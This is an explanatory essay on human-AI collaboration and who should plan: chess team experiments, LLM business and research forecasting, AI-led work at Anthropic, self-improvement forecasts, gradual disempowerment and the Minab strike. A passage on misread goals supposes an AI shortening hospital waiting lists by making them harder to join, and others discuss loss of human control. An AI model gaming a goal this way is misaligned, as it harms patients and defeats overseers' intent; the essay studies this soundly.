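Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a modern equivalent by comparing the positions in which the trained manager preferred Maia with those in which it preferred Leela. They used fifteen features, such as the number of pawn groups, the safety of the pieces and the freedom of the king. None separated the two sets well. The highest value was 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means a very large one. A neural network that combined the features could still choose usefully between the partners, but a simple weighted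 sum could not. A person managing such a team would therefore have no easy rule to follow.

This counts against using Kasparov's division to decide when people should overrule a modern program. But Maia is an imperfect stand-in for a person, because it picks moves one at a time and may lack the long-range plans a grandmaster would contribute.

#### Why confidence is a poor guide

Another natural rule is to follow whichever partner is more confident. It can fail even when both partners know exactly how reliable they are. Suppose a dispatcher and a program each estimate the chance that a delivery will be late, and both give only two estimates, 80 per cent and 30 per cent:

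| Dispatcher's estimate | Program's estimate | Deliveries | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 40 | 40 |
| 80 per cent | 30 per cent | 10 | 0 |
| 30 per cent | 80 per cent | 10 | 0 |
| 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 40 | 15 |

The dispatcher and the program are both well calibrated, meaning that their percentages match what happens. Of the 50 deliveries that the dispatcher gives an 80 per cent chance of being late, 40 are late, and of the 50 given a 30 per cent chance, 15 are late. The same is true of the program. Each alone would classify 75 of the 100 deliveries correctly. But an estimate of 80 per cent is more confident than one of 30 per cent, which amounts to 70 per cent confidence that the delivery will be on time. A manager who follows the more confident partner will therefore predict "late" in all 20 disagreements and be wrong every time, classifying only 65 deliveries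 correctly.

Predicting "on time" in every disagreement would score 85 here, but would do badly with other deliveries. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated estimates into a yes-or-no answer will do worse than the less accurate partner in some situations, unless it defers to the same partner essentially every time.

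The theorem covers only rules based solely on the estimates. A manager who has watched both partners for a year may also know that the program underestimates delays on market days, and can use that knowledge. Peng and colleagues also found guarantees for one kind of collaboration, in which one partner identifies the other's obvious errors. The amateur who watches KataGo for rings and otherwise leaves it alone is doing something close to this.

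### Sharing a decision in "hand and brain"

Partners can each make part of a decision instead of choosing between two finished answers. In hand and brain, a form of chess for teams of two, the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used this game to study how a strong program should direct a weak one. The hand was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, who are in roughly the bottom fifth on the site Lichess.

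One team had Leela as its brain. The researchers also built brains designed to work with a weak partner, the most successful of which was TREE. It looks ahead using Maia's move preferences and evaluations, so it concentrates on the moves a weak player is likely to make. With identical hands, TREE's team scored 60 per cent of the points against Leela's, although TREE scored about 0.5 per cent against Leela at ordinary chess.

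TREE predicted weak players' mistakes well enough to choose moves that the opposing hand would answer badly. When TREE got its own hand to switch to the move it had chosen, the other team's next move gave away an average of 4.8 percentage points in its chance of winning, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same. This made up for a loss on TREE's own side. The researchers compared each move with what Maia would have played without instructions, and found that TREE's instructions reduced its own hand's chance of winning by an average of 0.2 percentage points a move. These measurements don't support the obvious explanation that TREE asked for moves its hand could find.

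Direction from a strong partner still helped. A Maia that chose all its own moves scored only 40 per cent against the team that Leela directed. When a brain's instruction led the hand to the intended move, the team's chance of winning was 4 to 6 points higher than with the hand's original choice. It was 1 to 2 points lower when the hand moved the right type of piece but didn't make the intended move.

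These experiments show that the best player is not always the best director. They don't test Kasparov's division of labor, because both partners were programs and the stronger one directed. If the roles were reversed, an amateur would name the piece and a strong engine would choose the move. The amateur could then only limit the engine's options. Naming a knight, for example, would change the move only if the engine would otherwise have moved another piece, and would help only if the engine's choice was wrong.

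A human plan affects a stronger machine much as a small correction does, but for longer. Telling a chess engine to attack on the king's side makes no difference if it was going to attack there anyway. Otherwise, the instruction may override the engine's own choices for the next twenty moves. One good plan can therefore help more than many small corrections, but a bad one does more damage, and it may take most of the game to find out whether the plan was good.

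*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) paired 21 members of a chess club with a Maia rated 1500 for games of hand and brain. The players chose which role to take, because the study examined when and why people switch, not whether a human planner improves a stronger program. A test of that would use a program much stronger than the person, keep the person as the brain, and compare the team with the program playing alone.

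### The handover problem

Splitting the work creates another difficulty when one partner has to continue what the other began. Jon Kleinberg, a Cornell computer scientist who worked on both the theorem and the hand-and-brain experiments, discussed this on a KQED podcast in November. *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)* describes how even brilliant AI collaborators can set people up to fail by making decisions people don't understand or leaving them with tasks they can't finish.

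Suppose a program must choose between two plans and may have to hand over to a person halfway. The sharp plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time if the program finishes it, but only 40 per cent if the person does. The quiet plan succeeds 85 per cent of the time with the program and 75 per cent with the person. The sharp plan is better if there will be no handover, but if there is a one-in-four chance of one, the quiet plan is slightly better, at 82.5 per cent against 81.25. A program trained only on jobs it finishes itself would never learn to prefer the quiet plan.

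Hamade and colleagues tested this with a second format, tag team. Before each move, a coin toss decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays, and the partners cannot consult each other. The researchers liken it to a self-driving car that may need to return control to its driver at any moment. Their best program in this format, EXP, considers who might play the next two moves and picks the move with the best average result. EXP's team took 66.5 per cent of the points against Leela's team, although EXP scored 14 per cent against Leela at ordinary chess.

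The average loss per move shows how this worked:

| Player | Chance of winning lost per move |
|---|---|
| EXP | 1.37 points |
| Leela | 1.16 points |
| EXP's weak partner | 3.37 points |
| Leela's weak partner | 4.21 points |

EXP's moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but EXP's weak partner played better than Leela's weak partner by four times that margin. Part of the gap between the partners came from traps that EXP set for Leela's partner, so the gap overstates how much EXP helped its own partner.

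A program needs information about its partner to leave them a position they can handle. EXP normally worked from an exact model of its partner. When the researchers paired it with imitations of 23 individual players and gave it only a general model of players at that level, its typical score fell to 53 per cent, though it was still clearly ahead with 18 of them. Programs trained to work with Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but played in a different style. A program trained to work with one partner may therefore work poorly with another.

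Handovers do less harm between partners of similar strength. When Shoresh and Loewenstein chose a move at random whenever the players in their evenly matched team disagreed, the team scored between Maia and Leela, so the constant switching did not ruin both players' plans.

A person who plans for a stronger machine has the opposite problem. The machine can carry out the plan, but nothing makes it stick to it. An engine chooses each move afresh and will abandon a slow manoeuvre as soon as it rates another move more highly. The person then has to keep overriding the machine or build the plan into its instructions. Lando Norris could not override his car or build his plan into its instructions when it surged past Hamilton in Japan.

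## Whether machines can plan in business, research and software

Business and research lack the fixed goals and quick feedback of chess. When the owners of a publishing house say they want it to "grow", they may mean more sales, more profit or more authors, and a plan that serves one of these aims can damage another. If they start publishing children's books, they will never see what would have happened otherwise. Planners also have to choose the problem, as scientists do when they decide which experiments are worth doing.

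People may therefore keep the job of planning longer in these fields than in chess, but that is hard to test. Researchers can score a plan only once they know how it turned out, so they mostly study planning that gives quick, measurable results, which is also the kind machines tend to do best.

### Judging other people's business plans

Alan Turing told Claude Shannon over lunch at Bell Labs in 1943 that he wanted to build only a mediocre brain, like that of the president of a telephone company. It would take in facts about prices and stocks and answer "Do I buy or sell?" *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) retells this story and tests roughly that ability in large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots.

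The researchers chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, each with a target of at least $10,000. All had launched after the models' training ended. They collected and registered every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still open, so no model could have had access to the outcomes. Forecasters saw a summary of each project, about 500 words long, that left out its name and the money raised so far.

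The models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. Each of 346 managers judged three pairs, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI tools. The outcome to be predicted was the total each project raised.

| Forecaster | Pairs in the right order |
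|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 79 per cent |
| Best investor | 67 per cent |
| Managers combined | 56 per cent |
| Weakest investor | 52 per cent |
| Guessing | 50 per cent |

The paper's introduction puts the best person at roughly 60 per cent, but its detailed results give 67. The best model has a clear lead over the managers, but its lead over the best investor falls just short of statistical significance. The 435 pairs come from only 30 projects, so one surprise hit can change the result of 29 pairs. Csaszar and colleagues accept that the sample is too small to separate forecasters with similar scores. The result doesn't depend on one lucky model, though, because several others also beat the best investor.

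The conditions may have favoured the models, because GPT-5 wrote the summaries and an investor would normally see the product and meet its founders. Money pledged within a few weeks measures a project's appeal to buyers better than its prospects as a business. Business planning is hard because the evidence is vague and conflicting and feedback is slow, and the test includes only the first of these difficulties.

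No team of people and models outperformed the best model alone. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that performance fell when a weaker person joined a stronger machine.

### Making a plan and changing it

The forecasters in the Kickstarter test chose between plans that other people had made. Someone can do this well without being able to write a good plan, because a planner also has to think of the options and revise them when a rival cuts its prices or a supplier fails. Sceptics think machines will struggle to do this. Csaszar and colleagues quote Felin and Zenger's argument that innovative strategies "depend more on novel, well-reasoned theories than on well-crunched numbers". On this view, a program trained on existing text can recombine old ideas but cannot produce the theory that makes a new business possible.

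In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan as the chief executive of a company with several business units. Each model had to move money between the units, and the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing gave it conflicting advice based on different private information. The task ran over several rounds, and earlier decisions affected the company's condition in later ones.

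All five models were better at producing a workable plan than at judging how bold it should be. They scored between 79 and 93 out of 100 for keeping to the company's constraints, but 58 to 70 for boldness, which was every model's lowest score. They tended to side with one adviser, play safe when the evidence was mixed, or ignore the effects of earlier decisions. Models that weighed the conflicting advice more carefully tended to act less decisively.

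This is weak evidence about today's best models. The five models tested were small or old, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each tried the 13 scenarios only once. Two of the weaker models scored about 86 on the scenarios with the strongest conflicts, while the overall winner scored 64, which suggests chance had a large effect. The scoring rules also reflect the researchers' view of which shifts of money were acceptable, so a low mark for boldness shows disagreement with that view. Nobody knows whether the plan would have lost money. No human executives took the test.

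Allen and McDonald (2026) tested models in a business simulation, and other researchers draw different lessons from their work. Dai and colleagues cite it as evidence that models write coherent strategies but adapt poorly to change, respond weakly to competitors and struggle to set a company apart from its rivals. Csaszar and colleagues cite it to show that models outperform human decision-makers when the payoffs are well defined. Both can be right, because models that adapt poorly may still outperform people who do worse.

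There is fair evidence that models can judge business plans better than many managers, and some evidence that models have trouble revising their own plans. There is much less evidence that people revise plans better than models do. A useful test would put experienced managers and current models in charge of identical simulated companies, change the market halfway through without warning, and compare how each responds.

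### Who does what in mathematics

In mathematics, the statement to be proved is the goal and the route to a proof is the strategy. A recent result shows how much of the strategy machines can now supply. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as a group of towns. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted an algorithm with both properties for decades. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

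Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, settled the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. The problem is whether every operation of a certain well-behaved kind on a space with infinitely many dimensions must map some smaller part of the space into itself. A five-page paper shows that the answer is no by giving a counterexample. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes how Anthropic found and checked the counterexample.

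| | Minimum spanning trees | Invariant subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | Researchers, decades ago | Mathematicians, decades ago |
| Who found the approach | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | An internal Anthropic model |
| Who checked the result | Khanna, Putterman and Song, who also simplified it | Anthropic's researchers and proof-checking software |

People set the goals and machines found the strategies. In the first case, people also did the careful checking, the job Kasparov gave to the computer.

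The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that such results still leave out a large part of mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes his view that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Famous open problems are an easier test for AI because mathematicians have already decided that they matter, so a program can work on them without choosing a problem of its own.

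In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt tells a story in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls. He offers it as a future to avoid, not a prediction. It illustrates how a field can produce more and more proofs without making better choices about what to prove.

### What people still plan when agents write the code

Software companies have gone further than most in handing work to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described three kinds of assignment that the company's staff receive as they gain experience. A beginner might fix a broken export button. Someone more senior might design and carry out an investigation into why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

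According to Anthropic, Claude can now do much of the second kind of work as well as the first. People supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method". In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

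Choosing what to build next quarter is still strategy for the company, so the people who do it have moved up a level.

#### How much work Claude leads

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July, grouped them into 378 detailed categories and graded each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

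By August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and none was fully autonomous. A person who gives a general instruction and then supervises has handed over most of the strategy for that task. But Claude investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. An independent check on a sample of the tasks would make the figures easier to trust.

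People still seem to do the higher-level planning. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This finding covers what the companies delegate, which may differ from what the agents could do.

#### Faster coding and slower progress

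Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the typical estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of access to company data and interviews with about fifteen employees. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

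Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusion.

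The three figures measure different things over different periods, but a gap between them is to be expected if something other than coding now limits progress. In analysing the eightfold figure, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose half of a project's hours go on deciding what to build and interpreting results, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work. Even if writing the code took no time, output would only double. An eightfold rise means that the other work has sped up too, or that much of the extra code needed little planning.

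### Whether models choose good experiments

Much of that other work in AI research consists of choosing experiments. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) points out that an agent can propose far more experiments than it can run. Writing an experiment may be quick, but running it can take from hours to decades on a single processor. Deciding which experiments to run then becomes the main way to speed up progress.

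Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on real work. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models only what had happened up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

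Because the company picked moments where the person had gone wrong, a model could win many of these comparisons just by suggesting something else. The 64 per cent therefore does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from 51 per cent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

#### A contest between human and machine planners

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a fairer contest on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or teaching a model to resist malicious prompts. A planner, either a person or a model, described each experiment in words. A separate program, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

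This comes close to a direct test of Kasparov's division, because a person and a machine competed at planning for the same machine. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

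Researchers measured how much computing each planner needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3, though the plausible range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with it cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was the expert's pay.

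The models recently overtook the experts. Their multiplier doubled about every fourteen months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, which ignore how much computing they used, have not accelerated in this way. The models have therefore recently improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good the result is.

People still did some things better. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between repeats of the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could mistake luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn found no entirely new component in 540 of the models' submissions, but they found none in the experts' submissions either, so the contest doesn't support the view that people supply the original ideas.

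The problems all had a clear score that the planner could check as it worked. In a variant of four problems, the researchers hid the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. This is weak evidence that vague goals favour people, because with four problems the drop could be chance, and the experts had never had to work without the score.

#### Choosing the question

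Kanke gave models more freedom than TasteVal, where somebody else had chosen the problem. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each one, first working alone and then as a team of copies. They forecast the results and ranked the experiments from most to least worth running. Other programs then tried to run all 415 experiments, and three models judged them.

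The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5 per cent opened a new direction. The models also tended to produce similar ideas. For one paper, all four of the larger models wrote the same check first, both alone and in teams.

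The rankings would have been of little help to someone who could run only one experiment in five. A model's first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that it was any better than choosing the experiment the model had written down first.

The study included no human researchers for comparison, and they might have ranked the experiments no better. Other language models judged how valuable each experiment was. Each experiment could run for at most 45 minutes on one chip, which rules out most questions that a laboratory would spend a year on. The study is still the best evidence here that proposing experiments and choosing among them are separate abilities, and that models are better at proposing them.

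Models may choose badly partly because they lack experience. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 experiments to test whether models could predict which changes to a training method would work. Giving the models records from three other projects reduced their losses from choosing the wrong change by 78 per cent, compared with giving them none. In some cases, the records helped more than switching to another model.

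Human researchers develop judgement in a similar way, by seeing how earlier experiments turned out. If the result holds more widely, an AI company could improve its models' research judgement by letting them learn from its archive of failed and successful experiments. People who expect judgement to remain a human job would then need to explain which part of it models could not learn from such records.

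### How long human research judgement will matter

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his mind about this in the autumn of 2026. In his essay of 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions. He replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new theory may be worth more than a hundred proofs. AI companies mainly want to know what makes a model better or cheaper to train, and they can find that out by testing thousands of unremarkable ideas.

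His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already seen the value of attention, a way for a network to pass information between distant parts of a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have combined the existing pieces two years earlier. If so, persistence and wide reading might have been enough to find the design. However, it is much easier to see which pieces belong together after somebody has combined them, and a program in 2015 would also have had to choose them from among many ideas that led nowhere.

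Anthropic similarly argues that most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. It adds that research judgement may be another thing that models fail at for a while and then learn. But it acknowledges that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data.

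Some forecasts extend the recent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's calculation that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. His calculation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than those Claude already leads. If companies delegate the easiest planning first, as the erosion argument suggests, the last tasks could take much longer.

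#### Erdil's doubts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower change. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while his opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50 per cent. In that scenario, AI systems improve AI research so much that progress accelerates dramatically while the supply of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed.

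Their disagreement is largely about what happens once machines have good research judgement. Suppose better AI takes twelve months to double the speed of research. If the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and so on, research speed would grow without limit within two years. If each doubling instead takes twice as long as the last, because the easy discoveries are made first and later experiments need more computing power, the second would take two years and the third four. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that the acceleration would last long.

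TasteVal is relevant here because choosing better experiments partly makes up for a shortage of computers. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the chance that improvements in judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that their results from single-chip experiments with quick, clear scores also hold for experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

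Ordinary jobs may change more slowly than AI research. One reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that his claims were "not what I am seeing at all". Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he rejects the idea that a current model could already automate all office work. A marketing manager learns over several years which customers complain and which colleagues exaggerate, and few companies write such things down. People could therefore keep planning for longer in a marketing department than in an AI laboratory, which records nearly every experiment it runs.

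## Whether people should set plans even if machines plan better

Even if machines come to plan better than people, in marketing departments as well as in AI laboratories, people might still have good reasons to keep the planning role, because being the best planner is different from having the right to decide. A surgeon knows far more than a patient about operating on a knee, but the patient decides whether to have the operation and what it is for.

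### Can people set goals without planning?

The patient's position suggests that people could hand over all the planning and keep only the goals, but plans often change what people want.

A gardener might ask a surgeon to end the pain in her knee. If the surgeon recommends a new joint but warns that recovery will take months and that kneeling may be uncomfortable afterwards, the gardener has to choose between comfort and kneeling for the first time. She kneels for much of her working day, so she might decide to put up with some pain and try exercises instead.

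The same thing happens in public decisions. Suppose a council asks a program for the bus timetable that would carry the most passengers. The top result would carry 10,000 people a day but drop the only bus to a village of 400. Another would carry 9,700 and keep that bus. Few councillors would have thought to mention the village when they set the goal. Once they see both timetables, they may decide that everyone should be able to reach the hospital, even if 300 fewer people a day travel by bus.

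The gardener only had to understand what the operation would do to her life, and the councillors only had to see who would lose a bus service. People can therefore set goals well without being able to draw up a plan, provided somebody shows them the consequences they care about and some real alternatives.

That condition is hard to meet. If the program reports only passenger numbers and costs, the councillors will approve the first timetable without learning about the village. People who cannot plan at all will also struggle to notice that an option is missing. In medicine the usual remedy is a second opinion, and the council could ask a second program to look for drawbacks in the first one's timetable. This helps only if the two programs do not overlook the same things.

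In chess, the goal stays the same whatever plan a player chooses. But people decide much of what "a good bus service" means by choosing between timetables, so if they want to keep authority over a goal like this, they must keep some part in the planning, even if they only choose between finished plans.

### Reasons to keep the planning role

#### Legitimacy

A timetable helps some people at the expense of others, and no calculation can settle how many other journeys the village's bus is worth. People accept such decisions partly because of who made them. The villagers can question their councillors at a meeting and vote against them later. If a program imposed the same timetable, the villagers could fairly complain that nobody they elected had chosen it.

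This is a good reason for people to decide how to trade one group's interests against another's, but not which depot each bus should return to at night.

#### Responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, address the worry that autonomous weapons will create a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody is properly responsible. Campaigners and diplomats had proposed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but it was unclear what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

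- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can always trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A driverless tram that stops whenever someone steps onto the track could meet both, as long as its engineers and operators understood its limits and took responsibility for its failures. A person who approves each of a machine's decisions may still have no meaningful control, because those decisions may not reflect the reasons that person cares about.

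For planning, the two conditions require that plans respond to human reasons and that somebody understands the planning system well enough to answer for it. Neither condition requires a human to write the plans, but the second gets harder to meet as plans become more complicated.

#### Misread goals

A machine that misreads its goal does more harm if it plans well. If the goal is to shorten hospital waiting lists, a mediocre program might suggest a few extra clinics, while a very capable one might find that the quickest way is to make the list harder to join. Lando Norris had a smaller version of this problem when his car carried out a sensible plan for a fast lap while he was trying to stay behind Lewis Hamilton.

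A person can notice that a machine's plan misreads what people mean without having written the plan. The need for such review should shrink as machines get better at working out what people mean, but it may grow if their faults become harder to see. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports Anthropic's warning that such faults, still rare, could become more common while people understand them less and less.

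### Gradual disempowerment

So far the examples have concerned one council or one hospital. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what might happen if organisations everywhere hand over their work and decisions. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and workers spend much of it on things they want. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

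1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more work, including making decisions.
2. Organisations that keep people in those roles lose out to organisations that do not.
3. People earn a smaller share of income, so they have less influence as consumers. Strikes lose their force because employers can use AI instead.
4. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens.
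5. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the earlier losses harder to reverse.

This can happen without any machine rebelling. People might stay rich while losing their say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford basic needs because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy.

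This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that the process has begun. Labour's share of income stayed stable through a century of automation, which is some reason to doubt the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the thinking. A calculator, for example, did the sums, but a person had to know which sums to do. Their reply applies the erosion argument to the whole economy, so it also assumes that machines will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and identifies their assumption of uninterrupted progress. That assumption could fail if, for example, falling wages caused so much unrest that companies stopped building data centres.

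Even if the argument is right, it gives only limited support to keeping human planners. On this account, much of people's influence comes from being needed. A strategist employed only because the law requires one would have little bargaining power, because the company would not need the strategist's work. The law would preserve some deliberate human control, but not the influence that comes from being useful. Few people are strategists, so protecting everyone's votes and incomes would probably do more to preserve people's influence.

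### Reasons to give it up

The plainest objection to having people set the plans is that their mistakes harm others. Suppose an ambulance service handles 10,000 emergencies a year. Human dispatchers save 9,500 of the patients, and software would save 9,520. Keeping the dispatchers in charge then means twenty more deaths a year, and those patients gain nothing from the dispatchers' authority. Letting the dispatchers overrule the software might not help, since human-machine teams often do worse than the machine alone when the person is the weaker partner.

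The gardener's position differs because she bears the consequences of her own choice. The case for human authority is strongest where the people who decide either live with the result or answer to those who do. An elected board could decide how much slower ambulance responses in town may become so that remote villages are reached sooner, and leave the dispatching to software.

Competition also works against human planners. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI systems substantial control. If one freight company takes a day to review each new route and its rival takes a minute, customers will probably move to the rival. Both companies might prefer that everyone review routes carefully, but a company that did so alone would probably lose customers.

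A rule that binds everyone can remove this pressure. Formula 1 cars still have human drivers because no team may race without one. The FIA can enforce that rule by keeping a team out of its races, but nobody has comparable power over all the world's companies and armies.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the pressure starts before the machines are ready. If people expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it. A country could run short of good human planners while it still needs them, and those still working may also lose skill through disuse.

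An organisation can keep a person in charge on paper while the machine makes the decisions. If the person lacks the time and information to disagree, their approval is a formality. This may be worse than openly letting the machine decide, because outsiders believe a person is checking its decisions.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a serious test of this worry. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

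A single reviewer working all 24 hours would have had less than 87 seconds for each target. That is long enough to read a summary and glance at a picture, but not to find out whether the intelligence is years out of date.

However, many reviewers can work at the same time. If fifty had been on duty at all times, each target could have had 72 minutes of one person's attention. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. We therefore cannot conclude from the pace alone that approval was a formality. To judge that, we would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how often they rejected one.

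#### What happened at the school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. A United Nations mission reported 157 dead, while *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175. At least 123 were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

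The fullest explanation comes from American officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to the press. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, says the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

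Investigators also blamed excessive reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told reporters that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

#### Who made the decision

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude model reportedly ran in Maven at the time. He said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Petraeus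 stated a belief and Amodei described how such decisions work, so neither statement is direct evidence about who approved this target.

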